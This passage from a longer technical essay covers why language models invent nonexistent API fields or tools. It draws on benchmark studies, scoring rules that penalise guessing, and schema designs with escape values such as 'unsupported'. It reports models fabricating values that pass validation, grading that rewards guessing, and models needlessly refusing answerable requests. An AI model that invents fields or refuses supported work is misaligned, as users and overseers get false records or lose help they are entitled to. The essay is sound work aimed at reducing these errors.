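Even when every name is real, the values may be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh and colleagues gave 21 models 5,000 text passages with questions and schemas for the answers. They measured how often the output fit the schema and what share of its values exactly matched the correct ones. For the 16 models whose output fit the schema more than 97% of the time, only 75.4% to 83.0% of values were correct. The paper's summary gives a wider range for this level of compliance, 69.3% to 83.0%, but the lowest score belongs to a model with 85.8% compliance.

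In the clearest example, almost all of GPT-5.4's outputs fit the schema, but its value accuracy was 0.825, and fewer than half of its answers were correct in every field. The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong if the reference answer was "American". The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the figures probably understate what the models can do. In a smaller test on meeting transcripts, having the vendor enforce the schema changed three models' value accuracy by between −0.007 and +0.033.

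The invoicing assistant could make the same kind of error by writing 16 January when a user asks to move a due date to 15 January. The schema validator, the dry run and the server would all accept the call. The user knows which date they meant, so the application can show them the invoice number and the new date before making the change.

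## The case for training models to say that a field does not exist

Asking the user to confirm a change can catch a wrong date, but it doesn't help when the software doesn't support the request. When a validator rejects a call that sets `late_fee_percent`, the model has to stop trying and tell the user that invoices on their account have no late fee field. Developers who favor training want the model to say that a field doesn't exist when it has enough evidence, and to abstain otherwise.

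The other safeguards depend on the model saying when a field doesn't exist. Even with a complete schema in the context, the model has to treat a field missing from it as nonexistent. Under constrained decoding or in a repair loop, it has to return an escape value such as `unsupported` when no field fits, instead of choosing an unsuitable real field or guessing another name.

Only the model can explain a missing field in terms of what the user wanted. An application can print "Unknown field: late_fee_percent" by itself, but the user asked how to charge customers who pay late and probably never typed that name. A useful reply connects that goal to the missing field, gives the right one of the four negative answers and suggests another way to add the fee. The user may then ask whether a different plan has the field, or object that a colleague uses it every week, and a fixed message cannot respond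 to either.

Interfaces change quickly, which is a good reason not to rely on training for facts about them, but a weaker objection to training a model to answer from whatever schema is in its context. A model that has learned to answer from one list of fields can do the same with a new list when the company updates its software. But training only makes good answers more likely, and a company that uses a hosted model may have to leave the training to the vendor.

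### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organizes the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as the model being truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. An assistant misrepresents what it knows when it invents a field, and misrepresents what it does when it falsely claims to have sent an invoice.

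The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the updated text with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, although the update removed much of the detailed style guidance.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says that Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with in a product, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Claude should also acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. By that standard, if a field is missing from the complete invoice schema, an assistant with that schema should say that the field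 doesn't exist, not that it "may not be available". If the assistant has only half of the schema, it shouldn't deny that the field exists.

An assistant that always abstained would not meet the standard either. Askell and colleagues consider it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and they warn against assuming that an unhelpful response is automatically safe. They also say Anthropic does not want the model to help with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. Putting a late fee in the `note` field without explanation would be an example.

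The constitution also covers features that a company wants to keep quiet. A developer may instruct Claude to decline to reveal certain information, but not to give users false information that could deceive them. If the invoicing company were testing late fees with a few customers, its assistant could decline to discuss unreleased features. It should not tell other customers that late fees don't exist anywhere in the product.

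These documents describe what the companies intend, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behavior might not always match. The principles also don't specify how sure a model should be before it says that a field does not exist. How answers are scored in training determines that threshold.

### Why common grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that models guess like this partly because developers train and test them with grading that rewards guessing.

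Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this binary grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. The best strategy is therefore never to abstain, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for abstaining, but "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair answer with made-up details.

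On the main benchmarks, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. Companies compete on these scores, so they have a reason to train the guessing model. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would be outweighed by the many tests that reward guessing. They add that retrieval does not remove the incentive, since guessing still earns a higher score whenever a search fails to settle the question.

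They trace the errors back to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They show that such a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

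A model can infer that an invoice has a due date, but not whether the company called the field `due_date` or `payment_due`. If a small product's documentation appears only once or twice in the training data, the model will probably get some of the product's field names wrong after pretraining. Later training can teach the model to abstain, and a model that always abstained would make no such errors, so pretraining doesn't set a minimum error rate for the finished assistant.

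The argument is theoretical and does not show how many invented fields a different grading system would prevent, but it gives developers a reason to check their own training for the same incentive. If the invoicing company rewarded its assistant only for completed requests, guessing a field would never score worse than honestly saying that no such field exists, and would occasionally score better.

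### A score for asserting, denying and abstaining

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

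A question about whether a field exists can go wrong in two ways, so it needs two penalties. Let *q* be the probability, given everything in the context, that the field exists. A correct assertion or denial earns 1 point. Asserting a field that does not exist costs *a* points, and denying one that does exist costs *b* points. The expected scores are:

```
assert:   q − a(1 − q)
deny:     (1 − q) − bq
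abstain:  0
```

Asserting beats abstaining when *q* is greater than *a*/(1 + *a*), and denying does when *q* is less than 1/(1 + *b*). If both penalties are 3, the model should assert when *q* is above 0.75, deny when it is below 0.25, and otherwise abstain or look the field up. At *q* = 0.9, for example, asserting scores 0.6 on average and denying scores −2.6. At *q* = 0.5, both score −1, so abstaining is better.

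The developer can choose the penalties to fit the consequences:

| Case | *a* | *b* | Assert above | Deny below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A call that changes an invoice | 9 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| A question about a feature the user could buy | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| No penalties | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With no penalties, abstaining is never the best choice, just as under binary grading. Small penalties don't change this, because abstaining is best for some values of *q* only if *a* times *b* is greater than 1. A developer who set *a* and *b* to 0.5 would still be training the model to guess.

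Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalties in general benchmarks to real harm, because the harm differs by application and user. A company that develops an embedded assistant has an easier task because it knows roughly how much support time a wrong instruction takes up and how many upgrades it loses when the assistant wrongly says that `tax_region` does not exist.

Looking the field up can be better than all three answers. If a lookup always settles the question and the reward deducts 0.1 points for the delay, the model answers correctly and scores 0.9. With penalties of 3, it should look the field up whenever *q* is between 0.025 and 0.975, which covers nearly every case where it has any doubt. A large deduction for lookups would teach the model to skip checks that users would gladly wait for.

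The rule works only if the model's estimates are accurate. Suppose a model acts as though *q* were 0.95 when fields like this one exist only 70% of the time. It will assert that the field exists, and its average score will be 0.7 − 3 × 0.3, or −0.2. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing for this by stating different thresholds and checking whether the model's accuracy and error rate change accordingly. The rule also doesn't distinguish between a field that never existed and one the company removed, so training has to score the explanation separately.

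### Training examples from altered schemas

To train this behavior, a developer needs many questions about missing fields, along with the correct answers. Software can produce them by altering real schemas. It knows which field it deleted or renamed, so it also knows the answer, and people need to check only a sample. For the invoicing product, the examples might look like this:

| Schema in the context | Request | Answer to train |
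|---|---|---|
| Intact | Move the due date to 15 January | Call `update_invoice` with `due_date` |
| `due_date` deleted | Move the due date to 15 January | Tell the user that their invoices have no due date field |
| `due_date` renamed `payment_deadline` | Move the due date to 15 January | Call `update_invoice` with `payment_deadline` |
| `late_fee_percent` added | Add a 2% late fee | Call `update_invoice` with `late_fee_percent` |
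| Cut off after two fields and labeled incomplete | Move the due date to 15 January | Look up the full schema, or abstain |

Intact schemas matter as much as altered ones, because a model could get a perfect score by denying everything if every training question were about a missing field. If half of the fields exist, and a correct denial scores 1 while a false denial scores −3, that strategy averages −1. The two schemas in each pair should differ only in the field being asked about, so that the model has to read the schema to tell them apart.

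Adding fields to some of the training schemas prevents a related mistake. If `late_fee_percent` were missing from every schema in the training data, the model could learn that a field with that name never exists. It would then deny that the field exists even after the company introduced it.

The software has to remove a field completely. In the version 4 schema, `due_date` appears under `properties` and in the `required` line. Deleting only the first would produce a schema that both requires the field and forbids it. The model could then learn to spot broken schemas, which it would rarely see in use, without learning to notice a missing field. Descriptions, sample requests and other endpoints may also mention the name. But some examples should deliberately include an outdated help page, because real documentation contains such leftovers and the model needs practice trusting the current schema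 over an old page.

The proportion of nonexistent fields in the training data also affects how the model answers when its evidence is incomplete. Suppose a search overlooks 10% of real fields. If half of the fields in training exist, the probability that a field exists after a failed search is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. With penalties of 3, the model should deny. But if 90% of the fields that customers ask about exist, the probability after a failed search is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, and the model should abstain. A model that had learned to deny after any failed search would be wrong in almost half of these cases. The developer can avoid this by matching the proportion of nonexistent fields in training to the proportion in real questions, at least for examples with incomplete evidence.

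### Three ways to train on them

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers, is a good way to teach the form of a denial, such as naming the version, listing the available fields and offering an alternative. Every example should include the schema in the context, so that the answer follows from it. Otherwise the developer would be teaching the model new facts, which may make it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

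Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one better than the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. When the interface has no `due_date` field, the better answer is to say so, and the worse one is a call that invents the field. When the field exists, the better answer is a call that uses it, and the worse one is a needless refusal.

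Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and then rewards or penalizes them, so a developer can use the three-way score directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, generates several answers to the same question and favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model answers a question about a nonexistent field eight times, inventing the field in six answers and abstaining in two. Under binary grading that gives credit only for completed requests, all eight score zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. If inventing a field scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, the average is −2.25, so training makes the two abstentions more likely. If the model produced a correct denial, it would score higher still.

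Models may already have some of the internal information they need to say that a field does not exist. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, internally register whether a problem can be solved but often fail to say so when it can't. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 in the ten smaller models they studied. If a model already distinguishes answerable from unanswerable requests, training only has to make its answers reflect that distinction. For an obscure field, the schema still has to be in the context, because without it the model may be unable to tell whether the field exists.

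### When reasoning training makes the problem worse

Training for other skills can make a model less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises, outdated information and unknown answers. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers explicitly train such models. Using a larger model helped little. All of these models date from June 2025 or earlier.

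In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in tool use. They chose 296 tools and, for each one, had ChatGPT-4o write two requests that only that tool could fulfill. Two people reviewed every request, and a third settled disagreements.

In the no-tool test, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should tell the user that the necessary tool is missing. Another model judged each response for whether the tested model had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

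In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of tool-use tasks, and required it to reason before each action. The model's average reward on SynTool rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its error rate also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% on the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 100% on the distractor test.

They also compared models and settings that differ in how much they reason:

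| Model | Setting | Errors with no tool | Errors with a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to use tools without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to imitate a reasoning model | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained to imitate a reasoning model | 96.3% | 100% |
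| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The error rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the original Qwen2.5 model only on school mathematics, without tools. After the tool training, the model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points, so a decline in following instructions can't alone explain the higher error rates. Its score on a separate test of tool use over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at these tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

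Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning, because the two forms of tool training differed only in whether the model had to reason first. But the model trained without reasoning also learned less. Its reward reached only 0.28, so it may have invented fewer tools partly because it was less in the habit of calling tools. Another possible cause is that the model was never rewarded for declining, either on the mathematics questions or, apparently, on the tool tasks. That would fit the argument about grading, though Yin and colleagues did not test it by adding tasks without a solution.

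The 100% figure also needs some caution. The system prompt in the distractor test told the reasoning model to think first and then call functions, which may have encouraged it to use the wrong tool.

The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after the mathematics training, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics questions, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. So training on one subject had changed how the model processed another, although this does not establish that the change caused the errors. In the later layers, a simple classifier could tell correct responses from invented ones with at least 64% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. That accuracy is too low for a developer to use the classifier as an alarm.

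### What preference training cost

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had learned to reason before using tools. One was to instruct it not to use any tools beyond those provided. The other was to train it using DPO, with pairs much like those for `due_date`. When the tool was missing, the pairs favored saying that it was missing over making up the tool and its output. They favored using the tool over avoiding the task when it was available.

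| Qwen2.5-7B | Errors with no tool | Errors with a distractor | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reasoning and tool training | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction made little difference. DPO removed about a third of the errors in each test, but the model lost about a quarter of its task reward. It still invented tools more often than the original model, and it kept about half of the improvement in tool use. An invoicing assistant with an equivalent loss would no longer complete some requests that the product supports, such as changing a due date.

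Yin and colleagues tested one instruction and one preference method on one small model, and they acknowledge that other techniques remain untried. This isn't enough evidence for their conclusion that reducing these errors "unavoidably degrades utility". Their training did include examples with the tool available, so the result shows that including such examples is not always enough to protect the skill.

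DPO itself may have caused part of the loss. Its objective depends only on how much training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so the gap can widen while both answers become less likely. A correct tool call could then lose probability to a response outside the pair. Yin and colleagues also applied DPO after the tool training had finished, when the model no longer earned reward for completing SynTool tasks.

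The models are old and small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would invent a tool. When they had no tools, the newer Qwen3 models had error rates below 9%, far lower than Qwen2.5. But in the distractor test, they misused a distractor or invented a tool in 36% to 57% of cases. That test is closer to an embedded assistant's situation, because such an assistant nearly always has some tools. In the invoicing product, for example, a user might ask for a late fee when the only available tool is `update_invoice`.

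The tests don't measure whether a model uses tools correctly. A model that declined every request would make no errors in either test, and only the task reward would show that it had become useless. So developers should never judge this kind of training only by the number of things the model invents.

### Keeping the skill while reducing inventions

Training for both goals at once might avoid weakening the model's ability to complete requests. The developer would include altered schemas in the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use tools. The model would earn a reward for completing a request when the schema is intact, and for saying that the field doesn't exist or looking it up when the schema has been altered. Both kinds of task would continue throughout training, so any drop in the ability to complete requests would immediately lower the reward. Yin and colleagues call for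 objectives that combine the two goals, but their experiments did not include one.

Another option is to train the model to estimate a probability and let the application decide what to do with it. The model states a number *p* for the chance that a field exists, and training scores it by the squared error:

```
reward = 1 − (p − y)²     where y = 1 if the field exists and 0 if it does not
```

If the true probability is *q*, the expected reward is highest when *p* equals *q*, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence or its doubt. The application can then require 0.9 before a call that changes an invoice and 0.75 before giving directions to a menu. If the company later decides that false denials matter more, it can change a threshold instead of retraining the model. Kalai and colleagues cite work in this direction, including *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani and colleagues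 (2025), which trains models to reason about their uncertainty. The assistant usually doesn't need to tell the user the number, and doing so can sound strange, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

Developers may be able to reduce errors without further training by turning reasoning off in models that allow it. With a distractor, Qwen3-8B made errors in 36.2% of cases without reasoning and 56.8% with it. An application could turn reasoning off for simple questions about whether a field exists and keep it on for tasks with several steps. The gain may be small in larger models, since the difference for Qwen3-32B was only about 4 percentage points.

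A developer can also make the decision easier by giving the model an exact schema lookup. In both of Yin and colleagues' tests, the model had no way to look anything up. With the lookup, it doesn't have to estimate whether a field exists. It only has to report the result and suggest an alternative, which should take less training than judging from a partial schema. A company that cannot train its model can still provide the lookup.

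## Whether a required answer format makes models invent

A lookup can show that invoices have no late fee field, but the model can report this only if its output format allows it. Suppose the application accepts only calls to `update_invoice`, and each call must name a field to change. The model then can't report that the field is missing without breaking the format, because every valid answer changes the invoice.

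Defenders of strict formats point to the errors that these formats prevent. OpenAI tells developers that with Structured Outputs they don't need to worry about a model leaving out a required key or inventing a value outside a fixed list. Critics reply that a strict format can also leave no room for an honest answer, so the model invents something to fill the required field.

### What the defense assumes

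The strongest recent defense is a proof. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that masking can't make a correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the schema. Let *P* be the model's probability of writing the correct answer without a mask. At each step *t* of that answer, let *Z(t)* be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. With the mask, the probability becomes:

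```
P' = P / (Z(1) · Z(2) · … · Z(T))
```

Each *Z* is at most 1, so *P'* is at least as large as *P*. If *P* is 0.6 and the mask removes a tenth of the probability at each of two steps, *P'* is 0.6/0.81, or about 0.74. In tests on open models, limiting answers to the right kind, such as exactly four letters for a puzzle about four names, improved accuracy by up to 17.4%.

The dispute centers on the condition that the correct answer fits the schema. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails when a constraint excludes the correct answer. The correct answer then has a *P'* of zero, however likely the model was to give it without the mask.

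Other studies have found that strict formats lower accuracy, though often not by much. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for a format in the prompt lowered six open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Some newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy. In *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where models extracted data from images, GPT-5 got 62.7% of fields right with OpenAI's structured mode and 64.5% with instructions alone. All these studies scored models against known answers, so they don't show what a model does when there is nothing to report.

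### The same question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a benchmark published in July, tested that case with 40 social media posts on subjects such as health claims and parenting. Each post came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific description was invented, because the models had no replies to read.

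The input and the question stayed the same, and only the format changed:

- **Prose:** The model wrote two to four sentences and could say that there was no evidence.
- **JSON with escape values:** The model could enter `insufficient_evidence` in fields with a closed list of values, and `null` in text fields and lists.
- **JSON with required fields:** The model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and quote a typical reaction.

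The table shows the share of trials in which each model invented a reaction. Each cell covers 40 trials, except the Opus JSON cells, which cover 53 each.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
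| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose trials, in none of the trials with escape values, and in every trial with required fields. In one case, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

Ten of the thirteen models had a 100% invention rate with required fields. The format had no value for missing evidence, so a model could avoid inventing an answer only by breaking the format. The score therefore measures how strictly a model follows a format. GPT-5.5's other two scores suggest that it could tell the evidence was missing. The developer still gets a false record that passes validation.

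All nine open models often invented reactions even in prose, in 91% of trials on average, so required fields raised their rate by only about 9 points, to 100%. GPT-5.5 was the only one of the thirteen models to go from almost never inventing to always inventing. Usman's claim that "the form itself causes hallucination" therefore depends largely on one model's results.

### Escape values under enforced decoding

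In the main test, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. Usman also ran five open models with constrained decoding, which does enforce the format. Without escape values, the models invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials. This was nearly inevitable, because the engine allowed no truthful answer.

The version with escape values is more informative. In 203 trials, the models never used one for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. They used one 12 times for a field on how controversial the post was. Usman argues that the models avoid the escape value wherever it would cost them an answer. But Qwen2.5 accounted for nine of the 12 uses and Llama 3.1 for the other three. The remaining models never used it in any field, so they may have ignored it altogether. (Five models with 40 trials each make 200. The extra three probably came from a small version of Gemma 4, which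 Usman otherwise excluded because its output was mostly empty.)

Usman also tested an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, it cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 or two versions of Gemma 4. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered `null` in every field, and Opus resisted inventing sentiment with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials. Under constrained decoding, an engine enforcing the required fields would block Phi-4's `null` values.

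### Refusals and real evidence

The three Claude models behaved very differently when the fields were required. Haiku, the smallest, refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form. Sonnet filled it in with invented values 90% of the time. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Usman attributes the differences to training, which is plausible, but the test shows only that they don't follow model size.

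These refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON can't read them. A second test gave Opus 20 support tickets that listed details such as priority and call length but had no transcript of the customer's call. Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, with the status `insufficient_data` and a reason, which Usman calls a structured refusal. The object still doesn't match the schema, but software can detect it and show the reason.

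GPT-5.5 again invented content in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials across the three formats. With required fields, it chose a sentiment for all 20 customers, such as "frustrated" for one with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in three of the 20 trials but never a quotation, instead writing "no quote available" in that field. A model can't write such a remark in a field that only accepts values from a closed list. It can in a text field, but in a tool call the remark can itself cause harm. If `note` were required and the model wrote "no late fee available", the customer might read that on the invoice.

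None of the Claude models invented anything about the tickets in any format. Sonnet's rate of invention had been 90% with the social media posts, so a model's record on one subject is a poor guide to its record on another.

As a control, Usman added the transcripts to the tickets. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models then filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. The Claude models had therefore refused because the evidence was missing, not because of the form itself.

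### How far this applies to an API

PhantomFill has one author, Usman, who built its inputs from English templates. Each condition had few trials, but the difference for GPT-5.5 is too large for chance to explain. The 95% confidence interval for its score has an upper limit of 13% for prose and a lower limit of 91% for required fields. Usman ran GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their vendors' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman expects that these would have weakened the effect, but instructions meant for programming could also make a model stricter about formats. None of these four models ran under constrained decoding.

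The fields in PhantomFill also describe a text, whereas an API argument specifies an action for a server to take. A model that invents a crowd's mood may not invent a change to an invoice, so applying the result to an embedded assistant is an inference.

Research on tool calls gives some support to the idea that a required answer format makes models invent. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, used conversations in which either a required argument or a whole function was missing. In one, the model made up the value `my_token`, and the conversation still passed the benchmark because the user supplied the missing detail a turn later. GPT-5 asked for the argument in 97.5% of the conversations that lacked one, but declined to call the function in only 40.0% of those where it was unavailable. Most general-purpose models also asked more reliably than they declined,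 but GPT-5.4 asked in 44.0% and declined in 65.5%.

These models could reply in ordinary text, so a required format can't be the only cause of invented arguments. But if models decline less readily than they ask questions, it makes sense to give them an explicit way to decline.

### Null, missing and unsupported

The simplest fix is to let required fields be `null`, but `null` can mean several things. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extracting data from PDF documents, distinguishes fields that have a value, fields that are `null` because the document has nothing to put there, and fields that are missing from the output. It counts a missing field as an omission if the document gives a value, and a supplied value as a hallucination if the correct entry is `null`. A score that treated `null` and missing fields alike would not show whether a model had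 marked a value as absent or skipped the field.

An embedded assistant also needs a separate value, such as `unsupported`, for a field that the interface lacks. In a call to `update_invoice`, omitting `note` leaves the note unchanged and `null` may erase it, so neither can indicate that invoices have no late fee field. In an answer to a user, `"late_fee_percent": null` would mislead the user by implying that the field exists and is empty.

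OpenAI's structured mode marks some refusals so that software can detect them, but OpenAI describes these refusals as safety-based. A developer therefore has to add an option to the answer format for the model to choose when a requested feature doesn't exist.

### The invoice tool before and after

Suppose the developer has rewritten `update_invoice` so that each call changes one field:

```json
{
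  "name": "update_invoice",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id":    { "type": "string" },
      "field": { "enum": ["due_date", "note"] },
      "value": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["id", "field", "value"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

This looks tidy, but `field` is a required closed list with no honest option for a late fee. A safer version is:

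```json
{
  "name": "update_invoice",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "field":  { "enum": ["due_date", "note", "unsupported"] },
      "id":     { "type": "string" },
      "value":  { "type": ["string", "null"] },
      "reason": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
    },
    "required": ["field", "id", "value", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

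For the late fee, the model can now return `unsupported`, the invoice number, a `null` value and a reason. The application must stop this call before it reaches the invoicing server. The schema puts `field` first so that the model determines whether the product supports the request before it writes a value, provided the engine follows the schema's order.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for putting that decision first. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 requests for a value that a tool then failed to return. In 14.10% of cases, the model invented a value or gave a false reason for not having one. Telling it to check the tool's result lowered this rate to 6.54%. Requiring it to begin its answer with `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` lowered the rate to 0.87%. This second instruction also listed what counts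 as a failure, which may explain part of the improvement. Because the tool failed every time, the test couldn't show whether the model would sometimes report a failure when the tool had worked.

The new invoice schema still allows contradictions, such as `unsupported` with a value of "2%". A separate tool avoids them:

```json
{
  "name": "report_unsupported_request",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
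    "properties": {
      "request": { "type": "string" },
      "finding": {
        "enum": ["never_existed", "removed", "other_plan", "cannot_tell"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["request", "finding"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

`finding` is also a required closed list, so it needs a `cannot_tell` value. Without one, the model might invent an explanation for the missing field. The application should check the finding against its own records too, because Sethi and colleagues saw responses that correctly reported a failure but gave a false reason for it. `update_invoice` should keep its `unsupported` value, because a model under constrained decoding can't switch tools once it has started a call.

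The same idea works for structured replies to the user. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one programmer suggests using `anyOf` to let the output match either of two schemas, one for the normal answer and one for an `insufficient_info` object. This turns Opus's improvised refusal into a reply that the application can handle.

A program can look for gaps like these before release. Usman proposes flagging every required closed list without an escape value, and finds that this would have caught every case where a model reached 100%. The check should probably also cover lists with a minimum length and required dates, numbers and yes/no fields, which leave no more room for an explanation. It would have flagged the medical schema in which `true` was the only accepted value for an allergy check. A person still has to review the flagged fields,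 because some always have an answer. For example, every existing invoice has a `status`, so an escape value there would only let the model avoid looking it up.

### Which models would use the new option

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would probably use an escape value if the format included one, since they did so in all or nearly all of the PhantomFill trials. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 are harder to predict. When escape values were available, they invented nothing about the tickets, but they avoided inventing details about the social media posts in only 42% and 10% of trials, respectively. For the smaller open models, adding an escape value to a list may achieve little. Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters took the honest option in 40% of trials, and the other small models did so in at most 8%.

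Small models may use an escape option more often when it replaces the whole answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked open models short factual questions, with and without a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With no scoring rule in the prompt, the line raised abstention from 10% to 30% for Mistral 7B, from 10% to 53% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 6% to 18% for Phi-4. The same three models never used the escape value for the sentiment, themes or quotation under constrained decoding. The tasks were different, so this is weak evidence for offering the escape as a separate tool rather than as another value in a list.

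Letting GPT-5.5 answer in prose before it fills in the form could also help, since it was almost always honest in prose. This would help much less with models that also invent in prose.

Moon's results also show the opposite risk, that models abstain when they could have answered correctly. Twelve versions of four small open models answered only about 7% of the questions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line and a rule that made answering worthwhile whenever they were more than 50% likely to be right. They got 35% to 61% right when they had to answer. An assistant built on such a model might report that invoices have no due date field when they do have one. The schema lookup that follows `unsupported` in a repair loop would catch this error.

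## Whether newer models and stricter instructions are enough

The two easiest remedies for invented fields are switching to a newer model and adding a firm line to the system instructions, such as "check that the field exists before you answer". Optimists expect one or both to be enough, since newer models generally make fewer errors and follow instructions more closely. Skeptics expect fewer invented fields but more needless abstention. For example, the assistant may stop inventing `late_fee_percent` but start wrongly telling customers that their invoices have no due date.

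Earlier tests of instructions had mixed results. One instruction hardly reduced the invented tools in *The Reasoning Trap*, while another nearly eliminated invented reactions in PhantomFill's prose format. Researchers have to pair each impossible request with a possible one to measure how many false denials an instruction causes. The closest test to this design uses database queries.

### Database queries as a parallel

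In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The model gets the database's schema, which lists the tables and the columns in each. If the invoicing company offered this, a customer could ask which invoices are overdue, and the model might write:

```sql
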